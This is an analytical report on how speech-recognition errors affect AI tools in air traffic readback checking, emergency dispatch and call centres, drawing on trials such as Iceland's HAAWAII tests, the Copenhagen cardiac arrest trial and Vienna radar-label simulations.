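A false alarm rate of about 12% in the trials and 67% on real traffic makes it look as if the software fell apart outside the laboratory. Most of the difference comes from how Helmke and colleagues define the rate:

False alarm rate = false alerts / (false alerts + true alerts)

The 11% is the share of alerts that were false, so it depends on how many readbacks contain errors. In the trials, two readbacks in three were wrong, so true alerts were bound to outnumber false ones. The checker flagged 6 of the 25 correct readbacks, or 24%. On the real recordings, it flagged 145 of the 2,113 error-free exchanges, or 6.9%. The rate may have been lower on real traffic because the researchers had picked difficult phrases for the trials.

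The Icelandic counts also allow a rough forecast for other places. The next table varies only how often pilots make mistakes, assuming the checker still catches 82% of errors and flags 6.9% of error-free exchanges.

| Exchanges with an error | True alerts per 10,000 exchanges | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, Cardosi's upper figure for towers | 82 | 679 | 11% |
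| 2%, the assumption in the 2021 paper | 163 | 673 | 20% |
| 4%, measured in Iceland | 323 | 659 | 33% |
| 6%, Prinzo's figure for approach control | 490 | 645 | 43% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because nearly all exchanges are free of errors in every row. If pilots make fewer mistakes, there are fewer true alerts but about as many false ones, so alerts would be least reliable in the safest airspace.

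The JFK data show the same effect where faulty readbacks are more common. Chen and colleagues tested a simple checker on 220 instructions to hold short of a runway. It wrongly flagged 18 of the 199 correct readbacks, or 9%, a higher rate than the Icelandic system's. Yet 19 of its 37 alerts were true, because almost 10% of the readbacks were faulty under the study's rule, which counted any omission from the instruction as a fault. Chen and colleagues doubt that controllers would accept so many alerts even if the recogniser never made a mistake.

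A stricter rule thus makes a checker's alerts look more accurate but also fills them with errors that controllers don't care about. Helmke and colleagues distinguish between an error according to the rulebook, an error the controller should know about, and an error the controller should raise with the pilot. They acknowledge that their results cover only the first kind. For example, a controller may not need to correct a pilot who reads back a slightly wrong speed, but does need to correct one who reads back a left turn as a right turn.

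Only 22% of the Icelandic errors, about 19 of the 87, went uncorrected. If the software waited long enough for controllers to correct the rest, it would give at most 19 true alerts and as many as 145 false ones. Some of the 19 would be for differences that the controller had noticed and accepted.

Without such a delay, the checker would have produced 216 alerts in 7.7 hours of speech, or about one every two minutes. Real traffic has silences, so the alerts would come less often. Still, Helmke and colleagues expect controllers to start ignoring a checker that is wrong too often.

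### How accurate the software would have to be

In 2021, before these tests, Helmke and colleagues had set a target. The checker should catch at least half of all readback errors, and no more than 10% of its alerts should be false. They then worked out what this would demand of the software. If w is the share of readbacks that are wrong, R the chance that the software extracts both the instruction and the readback correctly, and E the chance that it extracts at least one of them wrongly, then

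False alarm rate = (1 − w) × E / (w × R + (1 − w) × E)

They used the best results then available from real traffic, in which the software recognized 92% of controllers' commands correctly and 0.6% incorrectly, and rejected the rest as unclear. For pilots, they assumed 85% correct and 2% incorrect. These rates make R 78% and E about 2.6%. With w at 2%, the formula gives a false alarm rate of 62%.

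The formula is much more sensitive to E than to R. Even if the software extracted only half of all pairs correctly, the target would be achievable as long as E stayed below about 0.1%. At higher values of R, E can rise to a little under 0.2%. So it is better for a checker to reject a doubtful command than to guess at it.

The Icelandic software fell far short of this. It extracted 4.3% of controllers' commands and 9.7% of pilots' commands wrongly, which puts E at about 14%. Even perfect speech recognition wouldn't have been enough, since the error rates with human transcripts were still 4.2% and 5.4%. Some phrases were missing from the rules. One controller told a pilot to cross a waypoint called RAPAX at 08:38 or later, and the software failed to extract that restriction.

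The project also tried replacing the hand-written extraction rules with T5, an older language model. T5 got 17.6% of the Icelandic pilots' commands wrong, compared with 9.7% for the rules, and sometimes produced nonsense from simple sentences. Current models are far stronger, but the benchmarks in the section on wrong instructions suggest that they still extract many commands incorrectly when they haven't been trained for the task.

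### How one misheard word creates or hides an alert

A recognition error can make the checker flag a correct readback or miss an incorrect one. The table uses an example from the 2021 paper in which a controller clears an aircraft to flight level 100 and the pilot reads back 110. The transcripts are hypothetical, and the first row adds a correct readback for comparison.

| Controller says | Pilot says | Recogniser writes | Result |
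|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 and 110 | False alert |
| 100 | 110 | 100 and 100 | No alert, and the pilot's mistake stays hidden |
| 100 | 110 | 110 and 110 | No alert, and the pilot's mistake stays hidden |
| 100 | 110 | 100 and 140 | A justified alert, with the wrong level on the screen |

A false alert is a nuisance, but the controller can identify it by asking the pilot again. The two cases without an alert are silent errors, so nothing prompts the controller to ask.

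In the Icelandic results, the rules missed 5 of the 87 errors and raised 113 false alerts when they used human transcripts. With the speech recogniser, they missed 15 and raised 163. As a rough estimate, recognition errors therefore account for about two thirds of the misses but less than a third of the false alerts. These are net figures, since a recognition error can also remove a false alert by accident.

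The same pattern was more pronounced in the laboratory trials. Switching from human transcripts to the recogniser's output left false alerts at 6 but cut the number of errors caught from 48 to 42. Helmke and colleagues explain that when misrecognised words led to a wrong command, the software often rated the command as implausible and left it out of the check. This follows the advice to reject doubtful commands and limits false alerts. But the software does not tell the controller when it has skipped a readback, so the controller may assume that it has checked every one.

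A small change to the display would help by distinguishing readbacks the software has checked from those it couldn't check. The designs discussed so far don't mark this difference, and the retired controllers at MITRE wanted as little on the screen as possible. A later section discusses what such a mark might look like.

The share of failures caused by speech recognition varies between checkers. In the JFK test, all 18 false alerts occurred because the recogniser missed part of a correct readback. Its WER on pilots' speech was 32%, and the checking rule was so simple that little else could go wrong. The recogniser also got the runway wrong in 2 of the 21 faulty readbacks, so the checker missed them.

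Chen and colleagues suggest steering the recogniser towards words from the controller's instruction when it transcribes the pilot's reply. This would improve accuracy on correct readbacks, which are the great majority, and so reduce false alerts, but it could also make the hidden errors more common. If the controller says "one zero zero" and the pilot replies "one one zero" through static, the recogniser would be more likely to transcribe the reply as "one zero zero", just as a controller may hear the readback he or she expects.

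Steering the recogniser towards the callsign poses less risk to the numbers, though it could hide a reply from the wrong aircraft. For levels, headings and runways, it would be safer to transcribe the pilot's reply without giving the recogniser the instruction. As another safeguard, Helmke and colleagues propose running more than one recogniser and raising an alert only if all of them extract the same concepts. This would further reduce false alerts but leave more readbacks unchecked.

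### A speech language model as a checker

Chung's system, introduced in the opening section's easyJet example, uses a speech language model to transcribe each exchange and tag its contents. A program then stores the tagged items and compares the controller's values with the pilot's. The three calls to the model take a total of about 2.4 seconds, which is fast enough for a controller to correct most errors before the aircraft has moved far.

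The tagging's accuracy is harder to judge. Chung tested the model on 56 held-out samples, and it got every callsign, command and value right in 21 of them. Its F1 score was 0.955 for callsigns, but only 0.667 for commands and 0.674 for values. A readback checker mostly compares values. The samples were apparently human transcripts, so speech recognition errors would add to these tagging errors.

Chung blames inconsistent annotations for much of the shortfall. In one sample, the annotators marked "at one four knots" as the value and the model marked "one four knots", which means the same. In another, the annotators attached part of the wind direction to the runway number, creating an impossible runway 143, and the model lost marks for separating the two correctly. These complaints are fair, but a few examples can't show how many of the 35 imperfect samples were actually correct, and anyone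 deploying such a system would need to know that number.

The evidence on readback checking itself consists of two exchanges. The system correctly accepted one and correctly found the error in the other. Chung reports no detection rate or false alarm rate, so the results can't yet be compared with the Icelandic ones. The accepted exchange also suggests a practical problem, because the pilot replied with only a shortened callsign and the frequency, while the proposed database looks up earlier entries by callsign and command. A working system would need extra rules for such replies, much like those HAAWAII had to write.

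### What the FAA is installing in 2026

The FAA launched its largest AI project for air traffic on September 21, 2026. The $875 million system, called SMART, predicts congestion and adjusts flight schedules to reduce it. According to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), SMART uses data on planned airline flights, weather and wind, and the rollout begins at three Washington, D.C.-area airports. Ryan's *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026) reports that the system uses roughly 200 data streams.

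None of the functions in these announcements involves radio speech. The FAA's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026) describes SMART as part of a larger system for the agency's national command center, which balances traffic against capacity. Its users plan traffic flows, sometimes months ahead. *Flying* magazine reports that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Their union told NPR that it had no part in designing or testing the system.

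The FAA is also giving towers a display of aircraft and vehicles on the ground, which 100 towers already use. According to the FAA, the display uses the positions that aircraft and vehicles broadcast, so a misheard instruction can't corrupt it. For the same reason, it can show that an aircraft has entered a runway, but not that a pilot has just read back the wrong runway.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has promised new radios and voice switches, the equipment that connects controllers to their frequencies. According to Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, he described AI in the airspace as "a slow roll" that would at first give controllers information, such as routes around bad weather. He didn't mention software that processes what controllers and pilots say.

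By 2017 the FAA was demonstrating a prototype at JFK that monitored safety on the ground by recognising a limited set of phrases in controllers' speech, and MITRE's readback research was meant to inform later work. FedScoop's *MITRE researched air traffic language AI tool for FAA, documents show* later reported that MITRE had a prototype that processes controllers' and pilots' speech and was handing it over for "potential operational implementation". FedScoop couldn't find out what happened to it, and the FAA's 2026 announcements about SMART and the ground display don't mention it.

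## Emergency dispatch and call centres

A randomised trial in Copenhagen tested whether software that detects cardiac arrests helps emergency dispatchers recognise them. The software found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but dispatchers who saw its alerts were not significantly better at recognising them than those who didn't. The tests of readback checkers measured how many errors the software caught, but not whether controllers caught more with its help.

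### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes the software as a short cascade in which a neural network turns the audio into text and a classifier makes a prediction from the text. It contains no large language model. The software recalculates the probability of an arrest every second, using everything said so far. If the probability passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen, with no explanation.

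The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, the protocol required them to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

From September 2018 to December 2019, the service received 226,130 calls. The software processed 169,049 of them and missed the rest because its servers were too small for the load. It flagged 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of these to two groups. Dispatchers saw the alerts in one group but not in the other. The researchers then looked up each patient in the Danish cardiac arrest registry and excluded 4,283 calls without a confirmed arrest. They excluded about 300 more for other reasons, such as being repeat calls or resuscitation having started before the call. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

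| | Alert shown | Alert withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Recognition was 2.6 percentage points higher with the alerts, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = .15). A rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the result doesn't prove that the alerts were useless.

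The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had designed it to detect a 10-percentage-point difference, the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier study. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so alerts could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 points.

Dispatchers did so well without alerts partly because the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, which were evidently easier for people to recognise too. Across all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls that the software processed, dispatchers recognised only 77.5%. Blomberg and colleagues also suggest that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and become better at handling calls without one, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

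### More arrests found, at the price of false alerts

Over all the calls it processed, the software was better than the dispatchers at finding arrests and worse at avoiding false alarms.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity: other calls correctly left unflagged | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value: suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

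As with the readback checkers, most alerts were false because fewer than 1% of the calls involved an arrest. But dispatchers saw only 2,122 false alerts in 16 months, or between four and five a day for the whole centre.

When dispatchers saw an alert, it came about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest. If they had acted on every alert in both groups, including those they weren't shown, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses to patients who weren't in arrest, raising the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. That is about 28 unnecessary full responses for each additional arrest recognised. A service might well accept this if it has ambulances to spare, but otherwise it would have to consider which other patients would wait longer.

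Dispatchers evidently didn't act on every alert. According to Hildt, no study has investigated why, and the next section takes up the possible reasons.

### Which mistakes began with a misheard word

The trial can't show how many missed arrests or false alerts began as transcription errors. The records might show a missed arrest whether the recogniser turned "he isn't breathing" into "he is breathing", the classifier misjudged a perfect transcript, or the caller never mentioned breathing. Blomberg and colleagues don't report a word error rate (WER) for the recogniser. Trained reviewers studied the calls with confirmed arrests, but their task was to determine when dispatchers recognised the arrest and began giving instructions.

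Hildt writes that the software and the dispatchers missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer. This is indirect evidence that transcription errors were not a common cause of the software's misses, because dispatchers hear the caller's actual words and should often recognise an arrest that a transcription error hides from the classifier.

The totals fit that description. Dispatchers missed about 250 of the 1,110 arrests, and the software missed about 167. In the trial, dispatchers missed 8% of the arrests that the software had flagged. If they missed the same share of all flagged arrests, those would account for about 80 of the 250, and the software would also have missed the other 170 or so. On this estimate, dispatchers recognised hardly any of the arrests that the software missed. Most of these arrests were probably hard for anyone to recognise, perhaps because the caller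 described the patient badly or the heart stopped only later.

This estimate is rough and could leave out a few dozen arrests that the software missed because of a transcription error. A bad line can also make speech unintelligible to both the recogniser and the dispatcher, so garbled words may still be involved when the software and the dispatcher miss the same arrest.

The obvious place to look for false alerts is the 1,519 calls that received less than a full response, because the dispatchers apparently weren't convinced that the patient was in arrest. To settle the matter, researchers could rerun the classifier on human transcripts of a sample of the missed arrests and false alerts, as Helmke and colleagues did with the Icelandic readback checker. The sample should include plenty of callers with accents or dialects, since Hildt notes that the Danish recogniser had limitations with them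 and with people who didn't speak Danish.

The trial also provides no evidence on false reassurance, in which a dispatcher takes the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient's heart is beating. Dispatchers had little reason to do this during the trial, because an empty screen could also mean that the researchers had withheld an alert or that the servers were down. In routine use, after months of mostly seeing alerts when something was wrong, they might. A transcription error that suppressed an alert could then do real harm. The trial couldn't have detected such harm, because it left out every arrest that the software missed.

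### Evidence since the trial

Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review of research published up to October 2025, Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025) write that the trial "further validated" live support for dispatchers. They cite the recognition rates of 93.1% and 90.5%, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also describe it as a trial of 169,049 calls, but that is how many the software processed, and the comparison used only 654 of them.

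The same passage describes two other studies of emergency calls, neither of them randomised. In 108,607 recorded calls from Copenhagen, the software recognised 84.1% of cardiac arrests, in a median of 44 seconds, and dispatchers recognised 72.5%, in a median of 54 seconds. In the other study, of 851 calls about cardiac arrests, software identified 36% within the first minute and dispatchers 25%. Both studies support the claim that software can find arrests faster, but they can't show how dispatchers would respond to its alerts, and that response was disappointing in the trial.

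### Seattle's nurse line

*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the city's fire department signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019 with Corti, the Danish company whose software the Copenhagen research tested. Unlike the Copenhagen research, the department at first used the AI only to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions on completed calls. Staff can review only a small share of these calls, and the software could check far more. A recognition error at that stage can't delay an ambulance, but it might lead to unfair criticism of a dispatcher.

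In December 2023 the department began using the software during live calls. The software now analyses every 911 medical call, and when one seems suitable for a nurse, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance straight away. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, runs the line from Texas and can offer callers with minor problems a telemedicine appointment or a community clinic. But the city's usual limits on ambulance response times don't apply to callers on the nurse line, and some may wait hours.

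This changes which recognition errors are dangerous. In Copenhagen, if the recogniser missed a symptom, the dispatcher might get no alert and would handle the call as usual. In Seattle, missing a symptom could itself trigger a prompt. A caller might describe a sore ankle and then add that her chest feels tight. If the transcript contains only the ankle, she looks like a good candidate for the nurse line. The dispatcher has heard her mention her chest and can ignore the prompt, and the nurse will question her again, so either could still catch the error. But if the dispatcher wrongly accepts the prompt, her care is delayed.

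KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports the department's case for the prompts. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council in September 2026 that his department had few units and a fast-rising number of calls, and that dispatchers, not the AI, make the final decision. According to Beekman, the department doesn't penalise dispatchers who ignore a prompt. A well-chosen transfer of a minor complaint keeps an ambulance available for a patient with a serious one.

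It is hard to tell whether Seattle's dispatchers are transferring the right callers to the nurse line. In a Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, who was also an author of the Copenhagen trial, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson later corrected the figure to 32%. Both figures measure only the number of transfers, and an increase is an improvement only if those callers didn't need an ambulance. Corti says the increase was in line with the department's protocols, but an assistant chief told Beekman that the department had no figures to share on whether AI was improving outcomes for callers. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would reduce differences in how often dispatchers used the nurse line, but he said they hadn't.

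At a 2025 symposium he nevertheless said that the work had validated the system and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The evidence Beekman describes doesn't justify that, because a rise in transfers doesn't show how often the software mishears callers, and a mistake in a serious call would do more harm.

The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that a technology officer in the city government had warned the department in 2019 that using AI on medical calls carried equity risks. She recommended safeguards, including a plan to tell the public about the project, but apparently little was done to carry them out. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the department to suspend the software until it has completed a public evaluation.

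Speech recognisers make more errors with some accents, especially in noise, so concern about callers with those accents is reasonable. But higher error rates in the transcripts don't by themselves show that dispatchers wrongly transfer more of these callers. To find out, a dispatch centre would have to compare transfers and their outcomes across groups of callers. It would also need to know how often dispatchers refuse transfers that the software prompts, because they may be correcting much of the bias themselves, which takes time and attention.

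### What other centres use AI for

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals published in December 2026. A centre that has only asked for a sales demonstration might count as evaluating it, so the share that relies on AI during live calls is presumably lower. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human workers.

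Recognition errors enter during transcription, and most of the other tools work from the transcript. A centre that adopts transcription first, as a low-risk replacement for routine typing, should therefore measure its accuracy before adding tools that depend on it.

**Live transcripts and notes.** A running transcript lets a call-taker check a street name without asking the caller to repeat it. Snohomish County, near Seattle, is piloting an assistant called Cora for its emergency calls. According to KIRO 7, Cora can log notes and addresses. It can also show call-takers guides and questions that suit the emergency, so they don't have to search a binder, but it doesn't tell them what to say.

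One misrecognised word in an address can send a crew to the wrong place. The call-taker can compare the logged address with what the caller said, but the crew sees only the address on the screen. The location of the caller's phone provides an independent check, much as radar does for callsigns, but it doesn't help when the emergency is somewhere else, such as when someone calls about a parent in another town.

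**Keyword flags.** Some tools search the live transcript for words such as "gun" or "not breathing" and alert the call-taker, who can send help while the caller is still talking. The Copenhagen alert worked similarly but used a trained classifier instead of a word list. If the recogniser misses a keyword, the call proceeds as it would have without the software. If it inserts a keyword the caller never said, or drops the "no" from "no gun", the call-taker could send the wrong kind of response. The call-taker can correct this by radio, but only after noticing the mistake.

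New Orleans screens 911 calls for duplicate reports of the same crash. Many drivers who pass a wreck may call, and someone with a different emergency has to wait behind them. Screening can shorten that wait considerably. However, it is hard to tell a duplicate from a report of a second crash nearby, because the two may differ by only one number, such as a motorway exit or a street address. If the recogniser gets that number wrong, a new crash can be mistaken for the one that crews are already attending.

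The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration describes a similar idea in *Improving 911 operations with artificial intelligence*. During a storm, software can send non-urgent calls about the weather or property damage to another department without anyone at the 911 centre handling them. Suppose a caller reports a fallen tree and then says it has trapped someone in a car. If the recogniser misses the second part, the software may send the call to the department that clears trees. As in Seattle, the error would deprive the caller of attention they would have received without the software. A centre could reduce the risk by diverting only callers who confirm that nobody is hurt, but the recogniser would have to get that answer right too.

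**Translation.** Translation tools could greatly help callers who don't speak the call-taker's language. *Beyond data entry* (Marcos, 2026), an opinion column, argues that automatic transcription and translation free dispatchers to listen to people and guide them. *Reimagining 911* (Peluso, 2026) covers new call-handling products whose functions include translation.

Translation also removes the best safeguard against recognition errors, which is the call-taker's ability to check the transcript against what the caller says. If the caller speaks Vietnamese and the call-taker doesn't, the recogniser turns the speech into Vietnamese text and another program translates that text into English. A misheard word can then become a fluent English sentence with the wrong meaning. Errors can also occur in the other direction, when the software translates instructions such as how to position a patient.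 The call-taker can still hear panic, silence or gasping without translation.

The aviation readback offers a partial remedy. The call-taker can have the software repeat the address in the caller's language, so the caller can correct it if it is wrong. This works for a few important details but would take too long for everything the caller says. Centres should also compare the software with the alternative, which is often an interpreter. Waiting for an interpreter takes time, and interpreters make mistakes too. If nobody in the room understands the caller, an imperfect translation may be far better than none.

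**Automated answering.** WKNO's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that many centres are short of staff and receive many non-emergency calls, which some now let AI handle. Snohomish County uses a voice agent called Ava on its non-emergency line. The head of Aurelian, which makes Ava, told KIRO 7 that Ava operates in about 15 states and in about 40% of departments in Washington state. A regional centre in Massachusetts will use AI for non-emergency calls, with support for several languages, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). In eastern Washington, the county sheriff thinks such a system is probably worth the money if it keeps lines open and makes the service a little more accurate, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Spokane regional 911 service taps AI system to route non-emergency dispatch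 calls*.

In FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, a reporter tried Ava by reporting a car parked in a fire lane. Ava asked for a name, an address and the reason for the call. After a few more questions, it said that a dispatcher would review the report. The call took about three minutes. Aurelian's co-founder complained to the station that centres give call-takers elite training and then use them for minor work.

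Ava's calls are less urgent than those in Copenhagen, but no one at the centre is on the line. If Ava misrecognises the address, the reviewing dispatcher gets a report that looks correct but names the wrong street. Some people also call the non-emergency number with a real emergency, because they don't want to make a fuss or don't realise how ill they are. The software can transfer these callers only if it recognises what they say, and one mock call about a parked car isn't enough to measure how often it does. A better test would use callers with a range of accents and background noise who mention chest pain or a threat in passing, and count how many of them reach a person.

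**Summaries and records.** The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a pilot of another Corti product, which ambulance crews use once they reach the patient. The pilot was due to start in August 2026 and run for at least six months. An app transcribes the conversation while a crew member takes notes by hand as usual. The crew member corrects the transcript, and a language model then extracts details such as symptoms, medicines and blood pressure. The app links each detail to the transcript, and the crew member checks the details before pasting them into the patient's record.

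An error that the crew member removes before the language model receives the transcript can't spread further. The second check is weaker against recognition errors, for the same reason that word-for-word quotations in AI scribes' notes are. The handwritten notes help here because the recogniser doesn't influence them, and the department treats them as authoritative.

The plan has two weaknesses. According to the assessment, the pilot doesn't include recording, so a crew member who doubts a word has to rely on notes and memory. The department also expects the app to correct the spelling of medicines, which could replace a misspelt drug name with the name of a different drug. The assessment acknowledges that both transcription software and language models may create inaccurate records, and that errors in healthcare can affect lives. It also says the order of the steps may change slightly during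 the pilot, and it would be undesirable to leave correcting the transcript until the end.

Seattle thus planned more checks for record-keeping after the crew arrives than Beekman describes for the prompts that help decide whether an ambulance leaves immediately. Some difference is unavoidable because a dispatcher can't stop to correct a transcript during a call. But the department could correct a sample of transcripts afterwards and count how many prompts would have changed.

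### Ordinary call centres, health lines and crisis lines

Many commercial call centres use a similar cascade, usually called "agent assist". While a customer talks, the software transcribes the call, identifies what the customer wants and suggests an answer or a next step to the agent. This can spare a new employee a long search through manuals while the customer waits.

If the software gets the intent wrong and brings up the refund policy for a customer who wants to change an address, the agent will probably notice at once. If it gets a slot wrong, such as one digit of an account number, the agent may see a normal account that belongs to someone else. Slots were also the weak point in the Changi tests, although the rates measured there don't apply to a bank or an insurer.

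A buyer should ask how often the tool misidentified customers' requests and details on recordings from a similar centre, and how often agents then passed on wrong advice. Shorter calls and satisfied customers don't show that the advice was right, because a wrong answer can be quick and the customer may discover the mistake only weeks later. A low WER on the maker's own recordings isn't enough evidence either, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

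The call centre can also measure this by running the assistant on both human and automatic transcripts of a few hundred of its own calls and counting how often the advice differs in a way that matters. This would cost little compared with a mistaken payment or a missed fraud warning. Comparing the assistant's advice with what the agent did would also show how many of the bad suggestions reached the customer.

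Like the study in which clinicians graded faulty transcripts, a health line should count the errors that would change the advice to a patient. It should count them separately for each type of call, because an error in a medicine's name matters more on a poison line than on one that books appointments.

Crisis lines have more difficult audio. Callers may cry, whisper or stay silent for long periods, and some recognisers lose whispered words and invent text during pauses, as described earlier. A caller may also hint at danger without naming it. A counsellor on the line can correct software that only writes notes, but if the software answers alone, no person hears the hint. Test results from clear, ordinary speech are a poor guide to performance on these calls, so a crisis line should test the software on recordings of consenting callers, or realistic acted ones, before letting it respond to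 anyone.

### Documented and feared harm

Two deaths have drawn attention to these services, but neither shows that a recognition error caused harm. In 2022 Pamela Hogan, a retired woman in Seattle, called 911, and a dispatcher sent her to the nurse line. According to Beekman, she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, never received care and died in her apartment. Her estate sued, and EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026) reports that the contractor settled the case in August 2026 on confidential terms. The department didn't begin using live AI prompts until more than a year after her call. Still, her death shows how serious a wrong transfer can be, whatever its cause, so the accuracy of the prompts matters.

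The other case is a lawsuit by the family of a Pennsylvania firefighter, reported in *Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead* (Nicol, 2026). The lawsuit alleges that an AI chatbot answered when he contacted the national suicide line, and that after he described his plans, it asked about his pain level and a survey. No court has ruled on these allegations. Even if they are true, the cause is unclear. The software might have misheard him, understood his words but responded badly, or followed a fixed script.

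Nobody has shown that Seattle's prompts wrongly divert more callers with accents or disabilities, that a mistranslation has sent a crew to the wrong place, or that a screening tool has dismissed a second crash as a duplicate in any of the cases described here. These harms are still plausible, and the accuracy tests in earlier sections show that recognisers make the kinds of errors that could cause them. The tests do not show how often the people involved miss those errors.

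The lack of documented cases is less reassuring because no one is looking for them. Scoggins acknowledged to the Seattle council that his department had a gap in how it tracked calls sent to the nurse line. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that officials are considering tracking how long those callers wait for an ambulance. That would reveal dangerous delays, but to learn whether a misheard word had caused one, an investigator would also need the recording, the transcript and the prompt the dispatcher saw.

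## Whether operators notice recognition errors

People who defend these systems often point out that a human makes the final decision, as Seattle's fire chief told the city council. Whether that person notices a recognition error depends largely on what they can compare the software's output with. In simulator trials, operators who had heard or spoken the words themselves left between a quarter and three fifths of the recogniser's errors uncorrected.

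### What the operator can compare

An operator who hears the speech live can compare it with what the screen shows. This can expose even an error that reads naturally, such as a wrong but valid flight level, provided the operator heard correctly, still remembers the words and looks at the screen. Controllers are best placed to notice errors in the software's version of their own instructions. When they listen to a pilot through static, they may mishear the same digit that the software got wrong.

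An operator with a recording relies less on memory and can listen as often as needed. But replaying takes time, and few people will replay a message whose transcript looks normal, so recordings help mostly with errors that somebody already suspects. Reading the transcript can also change what the listener hears, as the forensic research below shows.

Someone who sees only text can notice an error only if the text looks odd or conflicts with other information, such as a map. Even a careful reader would have missed many of the errors in the Bradford and Leicester recordings, where about half of the substituted words made sense in context. A summary can make errors even harder to notice by removing the odd wording that would have alerted the reader.

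### Radar labels filled in by software

The best evidence on live checking comes from trials in which controllers checked the recogniser's version of their own instructions. After speaking an instruction, a controller may have to enter it in the aircraft's radar label, a small block of text beside its symbol on the screen. A recogniser can fill in the label instead. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management* (Helmke and Ohneiser, 2024) reprints a report of the most detailed trial, which Ahrenhold and colleagues ran in 2022 using the HAAWAII software. That software contains no large language model.

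Twelve Austrian controllers guided simulated arrivals into Vienna, at either 30 or 42 aircraft an hour. Each worked four 35-minute runs, two using the recogniser and two entering everything by mouse. Recognised values appeared in purple, and the controller could accept, reject or correct them. If the controller did nothing for ten seconds, the system accepted them.

The recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 3.1%. The software got 92.5% of the commands for the labels right and 2.4% wrong, and missed the rest. Afterwards, the researchers transcribed everything the controllers had said, worked out what each label should have contained, and compared this with its actual contents. The table gives the number of missing, wrong or extra entries that remained after the controllers' corrections.

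| Type of entry | Errors with mouse only | Errors with recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 69 of 1,950 (3.5%) | 34 of 1,978 (1.7%) |
| Speed | 85 of 1,102 (7.7%) | 19 of 1,183 (1.6%) |
| Heading | 112 of 936 (12.0%) | 23 of 894 (2.6%) |
| Waypoint | 40 of 598 (6.7%) | 42 of 604 (7.0%) |
| Arrival route | 101 of 301 (33.6%) | 23 of 289 (8.0%) |
| Rate of descent | 15 of 63 (23.8%) | 6 of 64 (9.4%) |
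| Approach clearance or frequency change | 25 of 1,367 (1.8%) | 49 of 1,372 (3.6%) |
| All, using the paper's totals | 445 of 6,317 (7.0%) | 198 of 6,384 (3.1%) |

An imperfect recogniser thus more than halved the total number of errors. Without corrections, the software would have missed or misrecognised about 7.5% of the commands, which is close to the controllers' error rate with the mouse. The software and controllers together made fewer errors than either alone because the software entered values that busy controllers would have forgotten, and the controllers fixed some of the software's mistakes.

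The size of the gain depends on what counts as an error. Ahrenhold and colleagues give headline error rates of 11% and 4%, apparently from an earlier count that included headings nobody needed to enter and counted some wrong values twice. Even the revised count may overstate the recogniser's benefit, because Vienna's controllers don't enter arrival routes in their normal work and didn't consider them important. Without routes and headings, the error rates are about 4.6% with the mouse and 2.9% with the recogniser, which is still a worthwhile improvement.

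The recogniser didn't help with waypoints, where its recognition rate was only 87%. Errors in approach clearances and frequency changes roughly doubled. By design, these entries appeared in a line of the label that was visible only when the controller moved the mouse over it, so a controller could easily miss a recognition error.

### How many of the recogniser's errors controllers fixed

The Vienna figures also give a rough estimate of how often controllers caught the recogniser's errors. If about 7.5% of commands went wrong and 3.1% were still wrong at the end, nearly 60% of the errors disappeared. Controllers changed 126 values with the mouse while 198 errors remained, which suggests a lower share, about 40%, if each change fixed one error. But this count leaves out values they cleared, and some errors may have disappeared when a controller repeated an instruction. The true share is probably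 between these two estimates.

This is a modest result for people checking their own words. But controllers have more urgent tasks than checking labels, and the ten-second rule treats a controller who is busy with something else as having agreed.

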